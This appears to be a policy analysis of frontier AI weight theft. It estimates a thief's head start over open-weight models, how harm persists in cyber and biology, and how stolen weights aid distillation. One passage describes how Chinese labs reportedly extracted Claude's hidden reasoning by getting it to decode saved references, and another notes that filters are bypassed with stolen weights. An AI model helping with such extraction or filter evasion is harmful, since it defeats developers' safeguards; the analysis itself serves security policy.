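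The most dangerous combination may be weak security up to the research automation threshold and strong security afterwards, as when the government secures the lab too late. The rival already has a model that can help it catch up, so the race is close. Neither side can count on stealing the final result, so each has more to lose by coming second. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to resist very well-resourced attackers before their agents pass the higher threshold. They say most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare, so a lab would have to begin well before anyone could be sure the threshold was near.

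## How fast a stolen model loses its edge

A thief's head start lasts until they would have had an equal model anyway. If the leading labs and their followers both keep their present pace, a subtraction gives its length:

head start = lag − age

How long a stolen model keeps its edge depends on how far the thief's best alternative trails the frontier (the lag) and how long ago the developer released the stolen model (the age). For a criminal group, the best alternative is an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. A thief who copied one of the best closed models on its release day would therefore have been ahead of open-weight models for about four months, or about one month if they had copied it three months later.

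The age can also be negative. If the thief takes a model three months before its release, the head start is 4 − (−3), or seven months.

Epoch AI bases its estimate on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a four-month lag should amount to about 5 points. But it measured an 8-point gap between open and closed models, which would take more than six months to close at that pace.

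The mismatch comes from Epoch AI's lenient test of when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model can therefore pass even when it is probably still the weaker of the two. When Epoch AI required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose to six months, which is probably closer to the lead a thief gains.

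How long a stolen model that never improves keeps its head start depends on how fast the followers improve, and not directly on how fast the leader does. Suppose the leader speeds up from 15 to 30 ECI points a year while the followers' free models still improve by 15. A copy that is 5 points ahead of the free models today keeps its advantage for four months, whatever the leader does. But the leader now gains 15 points a year on them, so a model stolen a year later would be 20 points ahead and keep its advantage for 16 months. Faster progress by the leader makes a stolen model fall in rank sooner, but the gain from the theft is temporary only if the followers improve quickly too.

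### How long GPT-5 stayed ahead

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's scores show how its position changed over the next 13 months.

| Release date | Model | Open weights? | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | Yes | 145.8 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | No | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | No | 153.5 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | Yes | 146.5 |
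| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Yes | 148.2 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | Yes | 151.6 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | No | 167 |

Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5 a little more than three months after GPT-5's release. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, appears to have been the first open-weight model to score higher than GPT-5, about eight and a half months after the release. A thief who copied GPT-5 on its first day would have been ahead of the open-weight models for all that time, though for the last five months GPT-5 was no longer the best model on the market. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5, but by the time it came out, anyone had been able to download a model as good as GPT-5 for more than four months.

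A Chinese spy agency might have been able to use a Chinese company's closed model instead of waiting for an open-weight one, but this would have made little difference. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, released in preview on the same day as Kimi K2.6, scored 150.2, almost exactly the same as GPT-5. The agency would have had a model as good as GPT-5 sooner only if a Chinese lab had kept one unreleased.

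These scores are uncertain by several points, so Kimi K2.5 may already have matched GPT-5 in January, less than six months after GPT-5's release. But a separate evaluation supports the later date. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released four days after Kimi K2.6, performed about as well as GPT-5.

GPT-5's head start was about twice the average lag Epoch AI reported, partly because open models seem to have made little progress in the second half of 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored less than a point higher than Qwen3-235B had four months earlier.

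The other reason is that researchers usually calculate a lag by starting with a new open-weight model and looking back to the first closed model that was at least as good. By that method Kimi K2.6 was only about five months behind, because Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score in November. But a thief wants to know how long a particular closed model will stay ahead, and GPT-5 had been ahead of every open model from August until K2.6 came out. Open-weight models improve in jumps, and one jump can take them past several closed models of different ages. The usual method counts only from when a closed model first reached the open model's new level, so it tends to understate how long the older closed models stayed ahead.

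GPT-4 is a more extreme case. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and finds that more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Meta's largest Llama 3, matched GPT-4. Yet Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the largest Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when Meta released it. The two used different tests, but both figures could be right, because closed models improved little on GPT-4 for most of that year.

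A lag is also shortest on the day a new open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026, when Moonshot published its weights. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day of its period.

### Why estimates of the lag disagree

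For DeepSeek V4 Pro alone, estimates of the lag behind the frontier range from two to eight months. According to CAISI, the results that DeepSeek chose to publish put the model level with American models about two months old. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at three to six months. CAISI's own tests found a lag of eight months.

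CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from student testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 1,260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

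Most of the disagreement seems to come from which benchmarks the testers use. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can tune a model to do well on tests it has seen, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

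Private tests can err the other way. People who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside companies, which may not run them well, and *How far behind are open models?* warns that this could exaggerate the gap. This is less of a concern with CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on rented chips with the developer's recommended settings, and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

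For a thief, the private tests are probably the better guide, because a thief wants the model to do new work, and a free model that has merely learned to pass well-known tests is a poor substitute. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although Raschka puts it only 130 days behind at its release. The paper rates the open-weight models of summer 2026 more highly, saying they can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

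### Longer lags on cyberattacks

The head start also depends on what the thief wants the model to do. Hacking is an obvious use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on simulated attacks against whole networks.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, four months earlier. The main simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the February models, up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse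 than a seven-month-old Anthropic model that was not at the frontier even at release.

AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. Its tests may also have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. The pattern still matters for theft, because a criminal who wants help with single steps of a break-in may soon be able to download an open model as good as the stolen one, while one who wants the model to carry out the whole attack may have to wait some months longer.

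Other measurements of hacking ability fall in the same range. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated the lag at 5.7 months from 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index.

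A general score can hide differences between skills. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tests. That week, a stolen American model would have given a thief no head start in building websites but a lead of months in hacking.

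### Whether followers are catching up

Subtracting the model's age from the lag gives the right answer only if the lag stays the same, and the evidence is mixed on whether it is shrinking or growing. AISI found that open-weight models released from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind on cyber tasks, while 2026 models were four to seven months behind. Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

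The lag may grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says Chinese developers could soon be as much as nine months behind, up from three to six months in September, though this is a rough forecast and the article gives no method for it. The United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies in Asian data centres, and the developer of the GLM models has reportedly postponed releases as a result. American labs have also made distillation harder. Either change would slow the followers and lengthen the head start.

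The table applies the main estimates to thefts at three different times. Each figure assumes that the lag doesn't change and that the stolen model doesn't speed up the thief's own development.

| Estimate of the lag | Stolen 3 months before release | Stolen on release day | Stolen 3 months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open model possibly level: 4 months | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |
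| Epoch AI, open model probably better: 6 months | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks: 4 to 7 months | 7 to 10 months | 4 to 7 months | 1 to 4 months |
| CAISI, five fields: 8 months | 11 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| Tom's Hardware, forecast for Chinese models: 9 months | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |

A head start of six to eight months from release day seems the most reasonable general estimate. It fits the stricter tests and the history of GPT-5, though a single strong open-weight release could shorten it considerably.

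The date of the theft affects the head start about as much as the choice of estimate does. A theft three months before release gives a head start six months longer than a theft three months after release, while the estimates differ by at most five months.

### Models that labs keep to themselves

All of these lags run from one public release to another. They leave out the time a finished model spends inside the lab before release, when a thief with access to the lab's network could already copy it. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low because leading labs don't always release their most capable models. If a lab never releases a model, the thief's head start lasts until the thief can get an equal model built by someone else.

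Holding a model back may also slow open-weight developers, because they can't collect its answers for distillation. Suppose they would normally need four months after a model's release to match it. If the lab holds the model back for three months, and the lack of answers to learn from adds two months, a thief who took the model on the day it was finished would be ahead of them for nine months.

The lag measured on ordinary models may be a poor guide to how long an exceptional one stays ahead. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, in GPT-5.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, which Lohn cited as a model outsiders could not try. AISI cautions that although GLM-5.2 matched the models of February, this doesn't mean open-weight models will repeat those later jumps.

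Followers can hold models back too. A Chinese company may have a model as good as the stolen one for weeks or months before it publishes the weights, and its government might be able to use the model during that time. If the leading lab and the follower waited equally long, the delays would cancel out for a state thief, but a criminal group would still have to wait for publication.

A lab that finishes a dangerous model and keeps it off the market makes that model more worth stealing than the ones it sells, so the lab needs to guard it better. Delaying training, as Anthropic did twice in 2026, doesn't lengthen the head start in this way, because there is no finished model to steal.

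### The falling cost of building an equal model

The training cost that a thief avoids also shrinks every year, as developers learn to reach the same ability with less computing power. The rate is very uncertain. The usual estimate, about threefold a year, comes from Ho and colleagues' study of language models from 2012 to 2023. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The plausible range was 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to between about fivefold and a little under twofold a year.

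Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after the main training run. Scher calls it a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a rough check on how fast the computing power needed for a given capability falls. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, was trained with about a sixth of the computing power used for GPT-4, from March 2023, and scored 7 points higher. That implies the requirement fell at least 2.8-fold a year. DeepSeek V4 Pro used about a seventh of the computing power of GPT-5 and came out eight and a half months later. If the two are equally capable, as CAISI found, the rate was about 15-fold a year. But Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and two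 pairs of models are too few to show that the rate has risen.

Treating cost as proportional to computing power, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost these amounts to match a year later:

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Time until $50 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | about $330 million | 2 years 9 months |
| 15-fold | about $67 million | 1 year 1 month |
| 60-fold | about $17 million | 9 months |

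The figures in the last column vary widely with the rate. At the low rate, a developer with $50 million to spend would have to wait almost three years to afford an equal model, so stolen weights would save it money for a long time. At the high rate, most of that saving would be gone within a year.

Even at the high rates, a developer needs more than money to match an existing model. These figures leave out the cost of staff and failed experiments, and the developer also has to know the methods that made training cheaper, many of which are secret. Part of the apparent fall in cost may also come from distillation, which makes it cheaper to catch up with a model that customers can use but doesn't help a developer match one that hasn't been released to them.

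Most thieves will never train a model, so the cost of training affects them only through developers who train models and give them away. Those free models also become easier to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier within a year or less. This especially helps small groups, which could hardly run a stolen frontier model.

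Groups that rely on open-weight models could wait longer if developers stopped publishing their best models. Alibaba, which has published many open-weight models, sells access to the larger version of Qwen 4 but has not released its weights, according to Tom's Hardware. If other Chinese companies did the same, a state with its own developers would lose little. But a stolen model might give a criminal group capabilities years before it could get them from an open model, even if several companies could already match the stolen one.

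## Why the capacity for harm fades more slowly

A stolen model can still do damage after the thief's head start is gone. In the 2024 interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Rodriguez asked Sella Nevo of RAND whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation surpasses them. He said it depends on what the attacker wants. For competition between countries, he accepted that the next generation matters, though he thought a theft might still give the attacker "years of advantage" over where they would otherwise have been. He rejected the idea for misuse, saying that if tests show a model can help someone do something terrible, he doesn't care that its developer has a better one a few months later.

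Nevo's figure of "years" looks high compared with a typical head start of six to eight months over open-weight models. He gave no calculation, and the figure is most plausible if open-weight developers stop publishing their strongest models. His point about misuse doesn't depend on the figure. However, a model can stay dangerous after its theft has stopped making a difference.

### Whether a free equivalent cancels the theft

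Suppose a criminal group steals a model in January, and in August a company publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Any attack the group begins after that would have been possible with the free model, so the theft is responsible only for what the group does in the seven months between.

In an invented example, the group has a 2% chance each month of carrying out a disastrous attack if it has such a model, and a 0.2% chance if it doesn't. Over seven months, the chance of an attack is about 13% with the stolen copy and a little over 1% without it, so the theft adds about 12 percentage points. After that, the monthly chance is 2% with or without the theft.

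Publication also gives the model to everyone else. If 20 groups would misuse it, together they would get as much use from it in the first eleven days as the thief had in seven months. By this reasoning, a government worried about misuse should worry more about what companies publish than about a single theft.

The argument holds only if the free model matches the stolen one at the dangerous task, not just on a general score, and only if somebody releases such a model. In AISI's tests, open-weight models caught up on short hacking tasks sooner than on long simulated attacks. If governments blocked the release of models above a certain level of danger, a stolen copy would remain rare. And if the thief leaked the weights, the theft would also give the other 20 groups the model months early.

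The effect of a theft also depends on defenders, and the lasting harm is greatest when they would otherwise have been ready in time. Suppose they spend the seven months building protections that bring the monthly chance back down to 0.2%, even for groups that have the model. Without the theft, the group would never have had a 2% chance, so the extra 12 percentage points come entirely from the theft. If defenders do nothing, the group would have had a 2% chance each month from August even without the theft, so the theft mainly brings a likely attack forward.

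### What defenders can do with the time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people can clearly foresee that AI will have some dangerous ability and when that ability is widely available. She doubts that governments can keep such an ability scarce for long, because it becomes cheaper to reproduce every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land.

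Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that falling costs help the leading developers too. A fixed level of performance gets cheaper to reach (the "access effect"), and a fixed budget buys better performance (the "performance effect"). So by the time small groups can build a model with a dangerous ability, the largest developers usually have a better model and can use it for defence.

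This advantage shrinks if extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders have had little room to pull ahead. If defenders' models were barely better than the attackers', defenders would have to rely on running more copies.

A theft gives defenders less time to prepare for the thief, though not for anyone else. If defenders can foresee an ability three months before a lab releases the model, and a free equivalent appears seven months after the release, they have ten months to prepare. A thief who copies the model on release day leaves them three months, and one who copies it three months earlier leaves them none. In each case, defenders lose exactly as much time as the thief gains over people who wait for the free equivalent. Defenders who don't know about the theft will still plan as if they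 had ten months.

The buffer may also begin late. Pilz and colleagues warn that a developer may not discover everything its model can do before the public can use it. A thief looking for harmful uses might find one before the developer does.

Toner suggests delaying the spread of dangerous abilities a little, forecasting them earlier and using the time gained to make society harder to hurt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had made a similar case, calling adaptation a "crucial complement" to restricting what AI can do. But if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

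### Cyberattacks and the effect of repairs

A stolen model that finds flaws in software becomes less useful as people repair the flaws. Each repair protects the machines that install it, whichever model an attacker uses. Defenders can manage this with a model only as good as the thief's if they find the flaws first.

Anthropic has released its strongest models in a way that gives defenders some of this advantage. According to Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the first users were vetted partners who defend critical software. The public version, Fable 5, has the same weights, but filters detect risky cyber requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, describes wider access. All users of the public version could now search source code for flaws, and all Enterprise customers could also use a product,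 powered by Mythos 5.1, that scans code and suggests repairs for a person to review. A thief who took the weights could run the model without the filters.

Using a newer model than the attackers can protect defenders "to some extent in some cases", according to Toner, though some people argue it will always keep them safe. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was far better than its Opus 4.8 at tests such as turning a flaw into a working attack, but only modestly better than the preview version of Mythos from earlier in the spring. A defender's model that is a few months newer than the thief's may therefore not be much stronger. Defenders would still have an advantage, because a large developer can search far more code than a criminal group with a few servers.

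Repairs may help most against long attacks. If they gave each of the 32 steps in AISI's main simulated attack an independent 5% chance of failing, the whole attack would succeed only about 19% of the time (0.95^32). Real attackers can often find a way around a blocked step, so the true effect would be smaller. But long attacks are also where a stolen model gives a criminal group the most extra help, because open-weight models are weakest at them.

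A security fix protects a machine only if its owner installs it. Toner accepts that changing how power companies and other critical services protect themselves may be extremely difficult. She also warns that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. A stolen model could then become more dangerous with age, at least until defenders found and fixed the newly exposed flaws.

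Fixing a flaw also doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it to get in. In the SolarWinds hack, Nevo told Rodriguez, the attackers first put hidden entry points into 18,000 organisations and then chose which to break into further. A thief with a short head start could similarly break into many networks before the flaws were fixed and exploit the access later. Spy agencies may need a stolen model for this less than criminals do. Nevo expects China, for example, to hold dozens or hundreds of flaws that nobody has publicly reported, because its rules require researchers to tell the government about any they find.

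### Biology and the problem of lasting knowledge

If a model helps someone work out how to make a biological weapon, the method still works after they delete the model. A better model might later help scientists design a treatment, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. They write that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for something that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

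Other defences can make a method less useful even without a cure. A person with instructions still needs materials and equipment, so governments can require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and control access to laboratory equipment. Toner also lists better disease detection, stockpiles of protective equipment, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses and a universal flu vaccine. A government might tighten screening or buy masks within a head start of six to eight months, but it would be very unlikely to develop and distribute a new kind of vaccine in that time. How fast a stolen biological capability loses value therefore depends on public health policy, which usually changes much more slowly than new models are released.

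All this matters only if models can supply knowledge that works in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A random 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models of summer 2025, with the models' misuse filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless virus and together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence.

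Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The AI group also got further through the work, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, they pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

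The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. So the result is better evidence against a very large benefit than against a moderate one. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the models they used are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

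Even so, someone who stole a leading model in mid-2025 to help novices would probably have gained little over a search engine. Both groups, with and without AI, named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so they seem to have used it for ongoing help and not just for instructions. A thief can get that kind of help for as long as they keep the copy.

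### What newer models offer trained people

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, the lower threshold, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2, the higher threshold, if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type. Anthropic found it hard to be sure whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, so it treated the model as if it had, as a precaution. It concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the unfiltered model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It classified Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September the same way.

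Anthropic also wrote that a well-resourced state that tried hard would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, though it didn't think such states were making this a priority. The admission is good evidence that a theft is possible, because a company has little reason to exaggerate how weak its own security is.

One test paired biologists with people skilled at using AI and gave each team 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. The task was beneficial, but it required skills that a weapons developer would also need. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Mythos 5.1, the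 specialists did slightly better, though the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs.

A handful of teams is too few to support firm conclusions, and because every team had the model, the time saved is only an estimate. Nobody tested the teams' plans in a laboratory, which matters because models that do well on written tests may not help much with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their summer 2025 trial partly because they did well on a test of practical virology questions, yet the models helped novices little in the laboratory. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a version of the same test, where experts average 0.22, but this alone doesn't show that it would help novices more.

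Other results from September point to limits that matter most for untrained users. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, which means it saved them significant time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has given an Anthropic model a 4, the rating for help at the level of a world-leading specialist. The model made overconfident plans and gave figures that were only guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught these errors, but others built on them. Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. An external report, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 depends heavily on exercises with human participants, which are slow to run and hard to repeat.

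If trained people gain the most, the thieves to worry about in biology are states and other groups with their own scientists. These groups are also the most likely to get past a lab's security. Such a team might finish months of planning in the first weeks of a head start. The laboratory work would still be slow and uncertain, but the team would keep its plans even if a free model overtook the stolen one before that work was done.

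## How far stolen weights speed up the thief's own development

The estimate of a six-to-eight-month head start leaves out any help the stolen model gives the thief's own AI development. A criminal group that trains no models would get no such help. But a state or company with its own AI developers could use the copy to teach its own models, train the copy further, or use it for research. Any of these could leave the thief with better models long after the copy was out of date.

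How much stolen weights help a developer depends on what it could already do without them. Chinese companies can study one another's open-weight models, and American companies accuse them of collecting answers from closed American models on a very large scale. The measured lag between Chinese and American models already includes whatever they gain from these sources, so a theft matters only for what it adds to those gains.

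### Why weights make a better teacher than answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A thief who has the teacher's weights gets much more information for this than a customer who pays for its answers. At each step in writing an answer, a language model gives every word fragment it knows a probability, then picks one. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 2%. The thief can train the student on all of these probabilities, while the customer sees only that the model wrote Canberra.

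Someone with the weights can read all the probabilities and train a student to match them. The student's error is usually measured as −Σ *p* log *q*, summed over every possible next fragment, where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* is the student's. The error is smallest when the two agree on every probability, including that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne. With a bought answer, the sum reduces to −log *q* for Canberra. A customer could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but measuring Sydney's 7% with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 650 answers for that single word.

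Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in its original sense is impossible through the services American companies sell, because they don't reveal enough.

Weights also make on-policy distillation easier. In this method the student model writes its own answer and the teacher model rates every word, so the student learns from its own mistakes. Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute these ratings for any text. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the later stages of training increasingly depend on techniques like this. The method is simplest when both models divide text into the same fragments, so a thief might have to design the student around the stolen teacher.

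Companies also hide much of the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This reasoning can teach a student model how to reach an answer. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude returns a coded reference to its raw reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another company sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract reasoning, and then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A thief with the weights could read the reasoning directly, without using an account that the developer could ban.

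One advantage of buying answers is that someone else's chips generate them. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power. A thief would have to generate the answers itself, but this wouldn't cost much. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. At RAND's 2024 rate of under half a cent per thousand tokens, generating 400 billion would cost at most about $2 million.

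A thief who has the stolen model might still use it to train a weaker "student" model, because the student can be small enough to run cheaply and a company could sell it with less risk of exposing the theft. The secret passphrase that Banerjee suggests for identifying a stolen model might not work on a student that was never trained on the passphrase.

Stolen weights would speed up a thief's development most if nobody could pay to use the model. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public. A thief with the weights of either model could train its own models on outputs that its competitors couldn't buy.

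### What American companies and agencies allege

The largest published counts come from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported a letter to two senators in which Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of generating a further 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic published much higher figures.

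| Company | Period | Exchanges counted by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
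| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their figures can't be added together. The first averages about 640,000 exchanges a day and the second about 1.6 million. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have become better at spotting it. If Lambert's estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange also applies to Alibaba, the May to July total is 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

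Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also used Claude to answer their own customers, secretly passing it some requests and presenting its answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes their claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

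U.S. agencies dispute the often-quoted $5.6 million cost of training DeepSeek-V3 because it leaves out the cost of data gained through distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offer no independent accounting.

These allegations are probably right about the main point, that Chinese companies collected American models' answers on a large scale. Anthropic traced accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says industry partners saw some of the same operators on their own platforms. Lambert, who is sceptical about how much distillation helps, also assumes that some Chinese developers train on Claude's text, and says this is why their models sometimes claim to be Claude.

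But the underlying records are not public, and Anthropic has an interest here because it campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the agencies' claims as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The agencies said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

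Some of the links between particular models are also doubtful. SecureWorld says DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on answers from American models including GPT-5. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, eight months before GPT-5, so the claim could be true only of later versions, such as DeepSeek-V3.2. The agencies also say that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 appeared in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, and for part of that time Anthropic had disabled Fable 5 worldwide because of new government restrictions. Lambert thinks the timing makes any effect on Kimi K3 unlikely.

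### Whether anyone has measured the gain

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much these campaigns improved the Chinese models. Anthropic gives no figures, but it says its own research found that distillation can give "significant uplift" in reasoning, coding and long tasks, with fewer exchanges than the companies collected. It also says that a distilled model can become more useful for hacking or biology even if the exchanges contain little about either.

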